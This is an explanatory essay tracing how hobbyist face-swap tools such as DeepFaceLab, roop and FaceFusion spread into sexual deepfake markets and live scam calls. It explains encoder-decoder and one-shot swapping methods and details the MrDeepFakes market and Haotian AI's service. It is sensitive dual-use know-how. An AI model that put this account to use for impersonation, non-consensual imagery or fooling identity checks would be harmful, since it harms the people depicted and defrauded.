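# How hobbyist creative communities turned entertainment tools into attack capabilities

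## What are these tools, and who are the hobbyists?

Since 2017, amateurs have written and given away software that puts one person's face on another person's body in a video, makes a song sound as if a different singer had performed it, or draws a favourite character on request. They have done so mainly for pleasure, for status among their peers or as part of fan culture. Others have since used the same software, or parts of it, for fraud, impersonation and sexual harassment. The output is usually called a *deepfake*, meaning an image, video or recording made or altered with AI to show a real person doing or saying something they did not.

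A 2026 case shows how hobbyists and scammers can end up using the same tool. InsightFace, a small company, developed a face-swapping model called inswapper and put a version online for researchers. Hobby programmers built it into free programs such as FaceFusion. In May 2026 the journalist Joseph Cox reported that he had bought Haotian AI, a program for scammers that changes a caller's face during a live video call. Tom Cross of the firm GetReal Security examined the program's files and found inswapper among them. Cox's report, 404 Media's *‘HELLO BOSS’*, also appeared in translation as Chongluadao's *Discover the real-time deepfake software China is behind global scams* (2026).

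Even this well-documented chain doesn't establish that the makers of Haotian AI used hobbyists' code. Inswapper came from a company, so they could have taken it directly from InsightFace. Cox thought they had probably reworked open-source tools, but that judgement is about the whole product and goes further than the list of parts that Cross found. How much of such a case to attribute to hobbyists depends on what the parts are and who made each one.

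### Models, code and weights

A conventional program follows rules that a programmer wrote. A trained model starts as a long formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer runs examples through the formula, measures how far each result is from the desired one, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the formula does something useful, such as redrawing a face with a new expression, although nobody wrote a rule for it. The final numbers are the model's *weights*. The *code* is the ordinary program that lays out the formula, feeds in the photographs and saves the result. Someone with both the code and the weights can run the model the same afternoon, while someone with only the code must first gather data and pay for training.

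*Open source* software has code that anyone may read, change and redistribute. A model has *open weights* when anyone can download its numbers and run it. A product's code and weights can carry different terms. WaveSpeed's *Open Source Face Swap Software* (2026), a vendor's guide, lists inswapper's code under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, and its weights as non-commercial. InsightFace also sells commercial licences, and promises to review the intended use behind each one and refuse harmful ones. That review covers only customers who ask for a licence. Someone who has downloaded the free weights can ignore the terms, and the company cannot disable the copy. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on advanced open-weight AI, stresses that developers of much larger systems cannot recall a released model either, and that users can get round its built-in safeguards by training it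 further.

Strangers build on each other's work in two main ways. The older one is the *fork*, an independent copy of a software project that other people develop further. *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022), a study of one deepfake program's community, traces the program to the first widely available face-swapping code, which an anonymous user posted to a Reddit forum. The project's first leader copied the code to the code-sharing site GitHub, and later leaders rewrote it. Many other projects grew from the same post. If a developer gives up or adds a restriction that users dislike, other people can fork the project and continue it without that developer or restriction.

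The newer way is *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further on a set of new examples that is small relative to the original training data. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes how Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine learning researcher, took an open language model called GPT-J in 2022 and trained it on a published collection of more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful board on the website 4chan. His chatbot then posted on the board more than 30,000 times. Kilcher didn't have to build the language model or collect the posts, because other people had already put both online.

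Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights and leaves the user with a second full-sized copy. LoRA, short for *low-rank adaptation*, is a form of fine-tuning that takes fewer resources. It keeps the original weights unchanged and learns a correction to them, which it stores as two narrow tables of numbers that the computer multiplies together. A full correction to a 1,000-by-1,000 block of weights would take a million numbers, but a 1,000-by-8 table and an 8-by-1,000 table take 16,000 in total. The result is a small add-on file that a fan can make on a home computer and share as easily as a photograph.

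Hobbyists first swapped software by email and on bulletin boards. Gorwa and Veale date SourceForge, the first big hosting service for open-source projects, to 1999 and GitHub to 2008. *Model-sharing sites* such as Hugging Face and Civitai let users upload trained models for others to download. Some also let visitors try a model in the browser without installing anything.

### Four layers

Deepfakes depend on four layers of work, which the claim that hobbyists "invented deepfakes" conflates. The first is the research method, a published idea of how a computer might transfer an expression from one face to another, which few people can use on its own. The second is the trained model, which somebody has paid to train and which works, though often only for people who can program. The third is the packaged tool. *Packaging* turns research code into something a non-specialist can use by adding interfaces,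 installers, guides and help. The fourth is the community, the people who answer newcomers' questions when their first attempts fail.

Deep-Live-Cam, a free program that reached the top of GitHub's list of trending projects, performs a *one-shot face swap*, which replaces a face using a single photograph and needs no training for each new person. Biometric Update's *Free face swap tool goes to number one on GitHub* attributes the swapping to inswapper and relays a description of the program as several existing packages under a new interface. By that account, the makers of Deep-Live-Cam did not invent a method or train a face-swapping model, but the version they packaged was the one that became popular.

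Community help is easy to overlook because it leaves no product behind. The project Widder and colleagues studied ran a chat server and a message board where more than 500 people were often online at once, swapping advice and showing off results. Criminals pay for the same kind of help. Cox concluded that Haotian AI's real value to its buyers was technical support, since a technician installs the program for them and stays available in a private chat.

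Researchers who study abuse divide the field more finely. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) separates independently developed models from user-facing software and from people who make deepfakes for a fee, and treats code hosts and forums as supporting infrastructure. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) draws on more than a hundred sources to map eleven categories of technology, including training datasets, search engines, app stores and payment processors. The map omits the research method, which makes sense for people looking for somewhere to intervene now, but anyone who wants to know what amateurs added to professional work needs to include it.

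Deletions and closures also affect the layers differently. A code host can delete a project's page, but the weights stay on every computer that holds them. Closing a forum doesn't delete any software, but it cuts beginners off from help, at least until they find another forum. This movement of users to other sites or tools after one closes is called *displacement*.

### Who counts as a hobbyist

A *hobbyist community* is a group of people who build and share tools mainly for pleasure, status or fan culture, usually without pay or on donations. Widder and colleagues interviewed eleven members of one such community, a deepfake project. All were men, most were from the United States or Europe, and the most common age range was 35 to 44. Their median experience was seven years in programming and two in AI. No company backed the project, which took donations, and members became leaders informally,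 by improving the code or making impressive deepfakes.

Widder and colleagues studied a project at the respectable end of these communities. They chose it because it had taken a public stand on ethics and was willing to talk about it, and they warn against generalising from it to other open-source communities. People who post code anonymously and disappear, or who make abusive material and say so only among themselves, are much less likely to agree to an interview.

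Hobbyists can be hard to distinguish from other developers. Some developers use pseudonyms, and outsiders can seldom tell whether a pseudonym belongs to an enthusiast, an employee or someone with a paying customer. A Daily Dot article that circulated on the Nexa mailing list identified the creator of DeepFaceLive, a program for changing one's face on live video, only as a secretive Russian developer with the online name Iperov. Iperov was also a main developer of DeepFaceLab, then the most widely used open-source deepfake tool. DeepFaceLab overlaps with academic work as well. The bibliography in Ding and Suresh's paper lists a 2020 research paper about it with fourteen authors, one of whom signed as "Dpfks".

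Payment makes hobbyists even harder to distinguish from professionals. The members Widder and colleagues interviewed included professional deepfake makers and a man who ran a marketing firm built on the technique. Ding and Suresh put the number of paid deepfake creation services at more than 1,700. Some of the sellers may well have learned the craft for fun, but a person who takes a commission is a paid supplier for that job, even if they are otherwise a hobbyist.

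Professionals can be hobbyists too. Kilcher was a trained researcher and described his chatbot as a prank. A student may publish code for a degree and then spend evenings helping fans run it. InsightFace, a start-up in Hong Kong, is not a hobbyist by any definition, but many hobby programs use its free model. The most workable test of whether someone is a hobbyist is their main motive for a particular piece of work, rather than their skill or job title. By that test, the sellers of Haotian AI are not hobbyists, even if every part of their product was free.

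### Attack capability and dual use

In this field, an *attack capability* is a person's practical ability to use a tool to impersonate, defraud or harass someone. It can spread without any advance in the underlying science. A few specialists can gain this ability from a paper on face replacement, but many more people can gain it with an installer, a guide and help from a patient stranger in a chat room.

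Most of the tools are *dual-use*, meaning they serve both harmless and harmful ends with little or no change. *Voice conversion* makes a recording or a live voice sound like another person while keeping the words and timing the same. The same calculation can put a dead singer's voice on a new song or a company director's voice on a telephone call to the accounts department. In American policy, the term "dual-use" is narrower. NTIA, a US government agency, gives these examples of the dangers of a "dual-use foundation model": help for non-experts with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, powerful cyberattacks, and the evasion of human control, none of which describes a face swapper.

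Ding and Suresh think that blaming bad users of neutral tools lets developers off too lightly. They study *non-consensual intimate imagery*, sexual images of a person, including AI-generated ones, that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. They argue that some of the technology is itself malicious because its developers built it solely for that purpose. This is plainly true of DeepNude, a 2019 app whose makers trained it specifically on images of women, and calling it "dual-use" would be a euphemism. But Ding and Suresh put FaceSwap in the same ecosystem, even though the project has a zero-tolerance policy towards sexual content. They fairly object that no technical barrier enforces the policy. That makes FaceSwap easy to misuse, but it doesn't show that its developers built it for abuse, so the two programs should be judged separately.

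Whatever its purpose, a tool has a *marginal risk*, which is the harm its release adds beyond what existing tools already allowed. A new face swapper adds little if it matches existing ones in quality and is just as awkward to use, but it may add a great deal if it works from a single photograph, even if its pictures are no better.

### Three grades of evidence

Claims that a hobby tool lies behind a crime vary enormously in strength, and it helps to grade them.

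The best evidence is a *traced link*, where investigators have identified the specific tool used in a crime. For example, police might arrest a man for phoning pensioners in their grandchildren's voices and find a free voice-cloning program on his laptop, with the fake recordings still in its output folder.

A *shared component* is a part found in both the criminal tool and the hobby tool. For example, a security firm might buy a face-changing app on a criminal marketplace and find that it contains a weights file also used by a popular free program. Either tool's developers could have taken the file from the other's, or both could have taken it from a third party. The evidence linking FaceFusion and Haotian AI is of this grade. To strengthen it, someone would have to find something in Haotian AI that only hobbyists had written, such as a distinctive piece of their interface code.

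An *inferred link* is a connection that people presume but haven't confirmed. For example, a fake video of a mayor recommending an investment scheme spreads online, and a reporter points out that a certain free program could have made it. That program may have made the video, but a dozen others could have too, and nobody has seen the computer it came from.

Most claims about which tools were used are inferences, because victims and police usually have only the finished fake, and a program run on a private computer need not leave a record with any company. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026, identifies open-weight models as those whose misuse is hardest to prevent and trace. In 2025 Ding and Suresh wrote that about 200 "nudifying" programs, which produce fake nude images from ordinary photographs, were built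 on open-source models such as DeepFaceLab and DeepNude. But in a 2026 paper with Venkatasubramanian, they reported that sellers of such apps do not disclose which model the apps run on, and that they knew of no study connecting the apps to particular models. So for most of the 200 programs, the use of hobbyists' code is plausible but unproven.

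## How did a face-swap forum become a source of sexual abuse?

The forum was a source of sexual abuse from its first posts. On 2 November 2017 a Reddit user named "deepfakes" opened r/deepfakes, where he shared pornographic videos to which he had added the faces of famous actresses. Timothy Anderson, an electrical engineer at Stanford University, says the forum's purpose was to post and discuss such videos. The journalist Samantha Cole recalled in Vice's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women's Bodies* (2018) that when she tracked the user down, he was posting in a forum for pornography with celebrity lookalikes.

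The harmless swaps that people now associate with the early days came later. The *Deepfakes* entry in Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of internet culture, dates the first one it records to 25 January 2018, twelve weeks after the forum opened. A user called derpfakes put the actor Nicolas Cage's face on the comedian Andy Samberg and got more than 600 upvotes. Another of his clips, with Cage as Lois Lane in a Superman film, got more than 2,000. Know Your Meme covers what became popular, so it may have missed earlier jokes of this kind, but they were not the forum's purpose.

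### One encoder, two decoders

The first user built his program with Keras and TensorFlow, two free libraries for training neural networks, and took his pictures from image searches, stock photographs and YouTube. To put a celebrity's face on the performer in an existing video, the program first finds and crops the face in every picture of either person. An *encoder* then compresses each face into a short list of numbers, and a *decoder* redraws the face from that list. A colour picture 64 pixels square consists of 12,288 numbers. If the encoder can pass on only about 1,000, it cannot copy the picture, so it learns to keep what helps most in redrawing a face, such as the angle of the head, the shape of the mouth and the direction of the light.

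A and B share one encoder, but each has a separate decoder. In training, A's pictures go through the encoder and then A's decoder, while B's go through the same encoder and then B's decoder. The error to reduce is the difference between each redrawn face and the original. Write E for the encoder, D_A and D_B for the two decoders, and a and b for pictures of the two people. The program then tries to minimise

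L = |D_A(E(a)) − a| + |D_B(E(b)) − b|,

averaged over all the pictures, where the bars stand for the size of the difference, pixel by pixel. This is the *reconstruction loss*, and it would reach zero only if both decoders redrew every picture perfectly.

To make the swap, the program encodes each frame of A and sends the result through B's decoder, which gives D_B(E(a)). Because that decoder was trained only to draw B, it draws B's face, but with the expression, angle and lighting encoded from A's face. The program then pastes the new face into the frame. The swap depends on the shared encoder. With two separate encoders, the number that stood for an open mouth in A's code might stand for a turned head in B's, and B's decoder would produce nonsense.

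The program trains on two tasks that it can check, and the swap is a by-product. The formula doesn't measure the swap itself, because nobody has a photograph of B making A's exact expression in that exact frame to compare it with. The result therefore depends heavily on the pictures. If B's decoder has never had a picture of B in profile, it has little basis for drawing one. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that experienced makers recommended between 3,000 and 15,000 face images for a single person.

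The method also took hours, because the decoders start with no information about either face and the program must go through thousands of pictures many times before its blurry output resembles the people in them. Each new pair of people required new training. Dazed's *The crackdown on AI assisted fake porn is starting* put the processing time for one brief clip at eight to twelve hours.

Some press reports, including South China Morning Post's *Graphic 'deepfake' porn videos are being weaponised to humiliate women*, traced the shared-encoder method to work that Ian Goodfellow, later a Google researcher, led in 2014. In that work, one neural network forges images while a second tries to detect the forgeries. The shared-encoder method does not need a detecting network, although some later versions added one.

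### FakeApp and the ban

At first, users had to be comfortable with code. On 8 January 2018 another Reddit user, "deepfakeapp", released FakeApp, a desktop program that let people who could not code run the same kind of process. The Next Web (2018) reported that he had no connection with the first user and that r/deepfakes had 15,000 members by 25 January. Less than two weeks later the forum had more than 91,000 subscribers, according to a BBC figure cited in The Week's *Deepfakes*.

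Press coverage, as well as FakeApp, probably contributed to that growth. Cole's outlet, Motherboard, had published alarmed articles about the forum in December and January, and other news sites followed. One member later argued that 100,000 people were paying attention because of the press. The app and the publicity arrived so close together that nobody can use membership figures alone to separate their effects.

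Engadget's *Fake porn is the new fake news and the internet isn't ready* reported on 30 January 2018 that people were already using the app on "everyday people" as well as celebrities. Meanwhile, FakeApp's developer told The Register he was impressed by a user who had recreated the young Princess Leia of *Rogue One* almost perfectly. Another member of the community insisted that it had no malicious intent and was "painting with revolutionary, experimental technology". The makers may well have enjoyed the craft, but the women in the videos had not consented.

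Other sites acted before Reddit. The video host Gfycat began removing deepfakes on 31 January, and DW's *Reddit bans "deepfake" porn* (2018) lists Pornhub, Discord and Twitter among the other sites that had banned them. On 7 February Reddit closed r/deepfakes under its rule against "involuntary pornography", and Vice's *Reddit Just Shut Down the Deepfakes Subreddit* (2018) reported the company's statement that it had rewritten the rule that day. Nine days later Reddit closed r/FakeApp, where most of the talk was technical and the videos were mostly harmless.

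Some users moved to the message boards Voat and 8chan. Others went to MrDeepFakes, a new site that combined a library of pornographic deepfakes with a discussion forum. The site opened eight days after the ban on r/deepfakes (Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues, *Studying the Online Deepfake Community*, 2023). It closed in May 2025 after losing a service provider, according to NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025).

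### Faceswap and DeepFaceLab

The code that descended from the first forum developed along two main lines, Faceswap and Iperov's DeepFaceLab. Faceswap banned sexual content, so people making such content could run the program but could not openly ask for help on the project's forums. DeepFaceLab's GitHub page instead linked to MrDeepFakes eight times as a place for discussion and technical help, and described it as the biggest English-language community for sexual material.

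Those links mattered because they reached so many beginners. Timmerman and colleagues sampled thirty deepfake tutorials on YouTube and found that 56.7% linked directly to DeepFaceLab or its live-video sibling, DeepFaceLive. Videos that linked to or mentioned these tools accounted for 86.6% of the sample's views. Learners would have found little help elsewhere. On Stack Overflow, the main question-and-answer site for programmers, a search for DeepFaceLab returned fifteen questions, of which six had answers. Someone who only wanted to put their own face into a film scene could therefore end up learning on a site devoted mainly to sexual abuse. One forum member said he was a visual effects artist who worked mostly on television commercials.

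Members of MrDeepFakes also had practical reasons to prefer DeepFaceLab. Han and colleagues found that members praised how it handled objects in front of a face, its modest hardware needs and the help available, along with its developer's tolerance of sexual use. DeepFaceLab's developers said that their program made more than 95% of all deepfake videos, a promotional claim with no published count behind it that news reports have repeated as an estimate. Han and colleagues established only that most of the deepfakes on MrDeepFakes came from DeepFaceLab or Faceswap, based on what makers wrote about their own work. These accounts are better evidence than a guess from the look of a video, but they do not trace any particular video to a particular program.

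Sources disagree about whether the same people ran DeepFaceLab and MrDeepFakes. Briefly's *Largest deepfake porn site shuts down forever*, a machine-written summary of an Ars Technica article, calls DeepFaceLab the creation of "Mr. Deepfakes". The program's research paper, *DeepFaceLab* (2020), names Iperov as the creator and praises the MrDeepFakes forum. It does not identify its co-author "Mr. dpfks", whose pseudonym suggests a link to the forum but does not prove one.

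Han and colleagues found firmer evidence of an overlap. DeepFaceLab's creator appeared to be an active member of the site, where his account had a "Developer" badge. Several of his co-authors also appeared to be active there, in roles including staff member and administrator. In May 2025 a joint journalistic investigation identified a Canadian pharmacist as a central person behind the site. Patriquin (2025), in *Ontario pharmacist is behind notorious AI-generated porn site*, relays CBC News's finding that he ran it, while Bellingcat (2025), a partner in the investigation, more cautiously called him "a major figure". No court had made such a finding. The evidence supports a close working relationship in which some people had roles in both projects. It does not show that one person created the program and owned the site, and the best sources identify the creator and the owner as different people.

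The research paper mostly left all this out. Han and colleagues compared the 2020 version with the 2023 version in the journal *Pattern Recognition*. The later version discussed possible abuse more, including misinformation and harassment, but both presented visual effects artists as the typical users, and neither directly addressed sexual imagery.

### Help, shared faces and excuses

Timmerman and colleagues studied what people did on the two forums. They used 1,256 archived threads from the last eight weeks of r/deepfakes and collected more than 26,000 public posts made on MrDeepFakes from February 2018 to August 2021. They sorted the threads by topic, then read 148 general discussions closely for the opinions expressed.

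Technical help was the largest category of thread on both forums, at 49.2% on r/deepfakes and 42% on MrDeepFakes. More than nine in ten posters on each forum wrote ten posts or fewer, and the typical visitor came with one kind of question. Han and colleagues later found that 80.6% of question threads on MrDeepFakes received a reply, half of those within about three and a half hours. Answers on Stack Overflow typically came faster, but it had 26 million members, while MrDeepFakes had about 611,000. Accounts less than 45 days old started 39.3% of the question threads.

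Members also shared the large numbers of pictures that the shared-encoder method needs. They called a prepared collection of one person's face images a *faceset*. Gathering the images, cropping them and removing the bad ones was tedious, but anyone could use the finished set. Timmerman and colleagues found facesets or discussions of them for 455 people. Of these, 313 were women, and threads about women drew more than twice as many views on average as threads about men. Just over a fifth of the 455 were politicians, executives, journalists or religious figures, whose faces could also be used for disinformation, though threads about them attracted less interest than threads about entertainers.

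Hobbyists mostly shared these facesets for free. In Han and colleagues' data, only two of the 711 threads that offered facesets asked for payment. As with open-source software, each free contribution saved work for everyone who came afterwards, so a fan who assembled a collection of images of an actress's face made it easier for others to abuse her.

The discussions that Timmerman and colleagues read varied more than the videos did. A vocal group of members thought it wrong to make pornographic deepfakes without consent. Others replied that a video is not physical violence, that people had edited photographs in this way for decades, or that every new art form begins with pornography. One maker said he was not much interested in the pornography and was "just in it for the tech and learning."

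However, members who discussed fraud or deception opposed it, partly on principle and partly because they feared it would lead to new laws. Timmerman and colleagues found no thread in favour. People can evidently firmly oppose one misuse of a tool while taking part in another. These are the views of people who chose to post in public. When the researchers offered to pay for interviews, more than 250 people viewed the advertisement, but only one was interviewed.

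### The market

Commercial deepfake work grew alongside the free work. Timmerman and colleagues counted about seven requests a month for paid work on r/deepfakes, while MrDeepFakes had seventy in August 2021. Of all MrDeepFakes threads requesting a deepfake, paid or free, 98.5% were for sexual material.

Han and colleagues examined the site two years later. In October and November 2023 they collected its public posts, its user profiles and the written details attached to its videos, without downloading the videos. The site held 42,986 videos, with more than 1.5 billion views in total. The video labels named about 3,800 people. The researchers looked up the 1,942 who appeared most often and found that 95.3% were women, most of them actresses and musicians. Only 43 were political figures.

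| | Timmerman and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | December 2017 to August 2021 | Site as it stood in late 2023 |
| Material | Posts on r/deepfakes and MrDeepFakes | Posts, profiles and video details on MrDeepFakes |
| Close reading | 148 discussion threads | 263 paid requests and 25 guides |
| People targeted | 455 with facesets, 68.8% women | 1,942 most often in videos, 95.3% women |

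The two shares of women differ partly because the teams counted different things. One counted facesets, raw material that members can use for jokes or film scenes as well as pornography, while Han and colleagues counted only sexual videos.

The researchers also found 830 public requests for paid videos. Nearly 95% received at least one reply, typically within a day. Buyers and sellers usually settled the price in private, so the researchers could find usable prices in only 58 posts. These publicly stated prices averaged $87.50 and ranged from $1 to $1,500. Moderators told buyers to distrust any price under about $50. Prices were lower when plenty of face images were available and higher when the camera angles were awkward. Videos with male targets also cost more, because members had prepared fewer facesets of men.

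Some buyers had predictable motives, such as sexual gratification or a wish to humiliate a woman they disliked. But in 7% of the sample, buyers presented the commission as a contribution to the community, a video that other members would enjoy and that nobody had made yet. Some called the makers artists. Han and colleagues thought that this wish to contribute was a new motive in research on online abuse. It would be familiar to anyone who has commissioned fan art, and it helps explain why the market and the free sharing could exist side by side.

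### People who were not film stars

In 2019 the detection company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and classified 96% of them as non-consensual pornography. That figure became the standard summary of the early years, and Han and colleagues cite a later industry estimate of 98%. Both percentages cover only the videos that a company could find by searching. They exclude deepfakes that people kept on their own computers or sent in private messages, as well as fake faces in live calls, which leave no video online to count.

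Private circulation could do great damage, as it did to the Indian investigative journalist Rana Ayyub. In April 2018 she spoke on international television about the rape and murder of a child and the politicians who had supported the accused. Within days a pornographic video with her face on it was spreading through WhatsApp and social media, and strangers published her telephone number. She wrote in HuffPost that November that the shock had put her in hospital and that she had censored herself online ever since. United Nations human rights experts publicly asked the Indian government to protect her.

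Ayyub's account does not identify the program used to make the video. It was likely a hobbyist tool, since FakeApp and copies of the original code had been free for months by then, but this is an inference. The video also did not need to be flawless. Han and colleagues point out that such videos cause psychological, financial and reputational harm whether or not viewers believe they are real.

MrDeepFakes claimed to protect people without a public life by allowing only celebrities as targets, which for social media figures meant at least 100,000 or 200,000 followers, depending on the platform. But 271 of the 1,942 people whom Han and colleagues looked up (14%) fell far below that standard, and the researchers found no online presence for 29 of them. Two users had made more than 300 videos of 38 Guatemalan newsreaders, most of whom few people outside Guatemala would recognise. The researchers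 caution that some targets may have deleted their accounts because of the abuse, which would make them look more obscure than they were. The 14% figure could also be too low, because the researchers investigated only the people who appeared most often, and private individuals are more likely to appear once.

A few buyers openly asked for videos of people they knew. One wanted a video of a girl he had liked and another wanted one of his partner, and site-verified sellers responded to both. The second buyer later thanked the seller for the result and said he had supplied only a few photographs.

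The original method needed far more than a few photographs. An actress's films provide thousands of images of her from every angle, but most people have only some holiday snaps and a profile picture, which gave them some accidental protection for several years. By late 2023 that protection was disappearing. Han and colleagues examined 141 software projects on GitHub that forum members had linked to and counted 17 that needed very little data, including some that their developers said could work from a single picture. Forum members complained that these programs failed on complicated scenes, but some thought the results were very good for simple ones.

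## How did live face swapping reach scam calls?

In 2018, face-swapping software was hard to use on a video call because it took hours to produce a short clip and needed thousands of pictures of the person being imitated. In 2021, Iperov's program DeepFaceLive could swap faces live. From 2023, free programs built around one-shot models could do it with a single picture of that person. By October 2023, Haotian AI, which sells live face swaps to scammers, was taking payments.

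### A trained face on a webcam

Training takes most of the hours in the shared-encoder method. Once trained, the decoder can draw the face in a new frame in a fraction of a second. A webcam delivers about thirty frames a second, so a live program has roughly 33 milliseconds to find the face in each frame, encode it, redraw it and blend the result into the picture. DeepFaceLive can do this because the user loads a model that was trained in DeepFaceLab before the call. The program applies the model to the webcam picture and sends the result out through a *virtual camera*, software that other programs treat as an ordinary webcam.

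The Daily Dot reported that Iperov first showed the program's interface to a deepfake forum in late April, and that the program worked with Skype and Zoom. One early user, a Russian TikToker, appeared as Arnold Schwarzenegger on a video-chat service that pairs strangers at random.

Training a model of a face still took a long time, but only one person had to do it. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026), a Brno University of Technology study of identity checks, notes that users can download ready-made DeepFaceLive models of public figures. The researchers ran such models with six volunteers, so a model evidently works for people who had no part in making it. Ready-made models were enough for someone who wanted to pose as Schwarzenegger for a joke. They were much less useful to a romance scammer who had already sent the victim photographs of an attractive unknown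 person, because nobody had trained a model of that face.

### One photograph instead of thousands

The shared-encoder method stores a person's appearance in the weights of a decoder, so every new face needs new training. A one-shot model uses a single *generator* for everybody, which takes the person's appearance as an input along with the frame to change.

That input comes from a face-recognition network, the kind of model that matches a traveller to a passport photograph. The network turns a photograph into a list of numbers, typically 512 of them, called an *embedding*. Its developers train it on pictures of a great many people, until two pictures of the same person give similar lists and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones. Lighting and expression vary between pictures of one person, so the network learns to ignore them. What remains in the list is whatever makes the face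 recognisable. Write s for the photograph of the person to imitate, x for a frame of the caller and f for the recognition network. The generator G then produces the new frame

y = G(x, f(s)).

*Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (2025) describes inswapper as a closed-source model, presumably because InsightFace released the finished weights without the means of training them. SimSwap, an open-source research model from 2020, shows how such training can work. Part of the error that SimSwap's developers set out to reduce is the *identity loss*,

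L_id = 1 − cos(f(y), f(s)),

where cos measures how closely two lists point in the same direction and equals 1 when they match. The loss is therefore zero when the recognition network takes the new face and the photograph for the same person. A generator trained on this alone could ignore the caller and draw the same portrait every time. Other parts of the formula prevent that by penalising changes to the caller's pose, expression and lighting. When the photograph and the frame happen to show the same person, the right answer is simply the original frame, which gives the developers something exact to check against.

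After training on thousands of people, the generator can draw faces that were not among them. The training takes a lot of computation, but it happens only once, and anyone who downloads the weights can use the result. Recognition technology also makes impersonation easier here, because a network built to tell people apart supplies the description of a face that the swapper needs.

A generator working from one photograph has to guess how the person looks from the side or with an open mouth. Inswapper also draws a face only 128 pixels square, according to InsightFace's *The Evolution of Neural Network Face Swapping* (2025), which says later programs added a second model to sharpen the result. *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* still ranks DeepFaceLab's method as the most powerful but also the most demanding, and says fraudsters particularly favour swaps that need no training. Scammers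 gain little from cinema-quality video when the call shows only a small, compressed picture.

### The hobby programs

Roop, which appeared in 2023, offered one-click face swapping, and InsightFace credits it as one of the first easy ways to use inswapper. Its author later stopped developing it, but by then other people had the code. ReActor began as a fork of roop with simpler installation, and FaceFusion offered more features. Deep-Live-Cam, the program that topped GitHub's trending list, ran the same model on live webcam video.

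Security researchers now use these programs to simulate attacks by amateurs. *Can Tainted Pixels Expose Deepfake Videos?* (2026) tested a method for protecting videos against roop and FaceFusion, and described the set-up as a "realistic misuse scenario" for people without expertise. That is a reasonable assumption about which tools criminals would use, but it isn't evidence that a particular criminal used them.

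The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) covers 17 face-swapping tools discussed on darknet forums, Telegram and other social media between July 2024 and April 2025. Because the sample came partly from places where criminals meet, it gives some indication of which tools they were considering. About 11 of the tools were meant for creative work, entertainment or social media, such as memes and live streaming. Four had professional uses, and two appeared to be for security testing.

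Only five of the 17 tools could swap faces in real time, and only three of those could feed the result into a video check through a virtual camera or something similar. None could clone a voice by itself. The researchers took this information from the tools' websites and documentation and did not test the tools, so the count of five depends on what developers chose to advertise. To avoid helping criminals, the researchers withheld the tools' names, so readers cannot tell whether roop, FaceFusion or Deep-Live-Cam is among them.

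### Buying Haotian AI

Joseph Cox bought the face-swapping software Haotian AI. The sellers first spent weeks confirming that he had access to a powerful enough gaming PC. They then charged him $1,998 a year for the software and $498 for each custom face, according to Chongluadao's translation of his report. They took payment in Tether, a cryptocurrency whose value follows the dollar.

Tom Cross of GetReal Security lent a test machine, and a Haotian technician took control of it over the internet, turned off several Windows protections, installed the company's face-swapping program and had it working within minutes. The technician then demonstrated the program on a video call, using the face of the Hong Kong actor Andy Lau. It had controls for the shape of the nose, lips and jaw, and a button for removing acne.

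Cox sent selfies for his custom face, which was ready the same day. The first test, with Cross sitting in a dim hotel room, went badly. Cross has a different build from Cox, and Cox's features looked stretched and stuck on. Haotian's support staff explained that the software replaces only the features, so it works poorly when the two faces have very different shapes.

For the second test, Ian McGrew, a colleague of Cross's whose face was a closer match, joined a Microsoft Teams call from a Starbucks on public Wi-Fi. This time Cox shouted "Oh my god" when he saw himself. 404 Media reported that the fake Cox pinched his cheek, covered his nose and stroked his chin without breaking the illusion. McGrew could also pass a hand in front of his face with the fingers together, but spreading them warped the picture, and at one point his eyes bulged.

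Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, found that the wallet Cox paid into had handled more than $253,000 since 6 January 2026. It traced over $4 million into Haotian's wallets since October 2023. At the prices Cox paid, that would buy about 1,600 yearly licences with one custom face each. The number of customers could be well above or below that, since prices may have changed, some buyers will have renewed or bought several faces, and Chainalysis can count only the wallets it has linked to Haotian. Still, the payments suggest a specialist supplier with hundreds or a few thousand buyers, some of which may be whole scam operations.

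Haotian's buyers appear to be scammers. The security company TEHTRIS thought some of its promotional messages were aimed at "pig butchering", a fraud in which the scammer spends weeks winning someone's affection or trust before taking their money. Frank on Fraud's *Haotian AI* lists Haotian among the thousands of merchants on Huione Guarantee, a Telegram marketplace that the cryptocurrency-tracing firm Elliptic first exposed in July 2024. Merchants there sold money laundering, stolen personal data and websites to online fraudsters across Southeast Asia. Haotian's support staff also sent Cox a picture of a WhatsApp video call showing the logo of the police department in Washington, DC. The department said it had received no reports of scammers using deepfakes, though in November 2025 it had warned of people impersonating its officials on video calls.

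Losing its Telegram sales channel did little harm to Haotian AI. In December 2025 WIRED published an article about the company and asked Telegram for comment, and the official channel disappeared. Five months later Cox found the company still selling and updating its software. It had announced a new product in April 2026 for passing the selfie checks that banks and other companies use when someone opens an account. Cox also came across three competitors, one of which charged similar prices.

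### What the inswapper finding proves

Cross found several common AI libraries in Haotian AI, including Inswapper and others for selecting a face and refining the result. Inswapper is a shared component that Haotian's programmers could have taken straight from InsightFace, so its presence doesn't show that they used a hobbyist's program.

The number of photographs Haotian requested also fits the finding. Haotian asked Cox for three to eight, which is enough for a one-shot model but far too few for the old method, for which experienced makers recommended at least 3,000. Firc and colleagues gave FaceFusion four photographs of each person in their tests. The $498 "custom model" may therefore involve little or no training, although Cross's findings don't establish this.

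Roop was spreading inswapper among hobbyists in 2023, and Haotian's traced income began that autumn. These dates are also consistent with a connection between the two, but they don't establish who copied whom.

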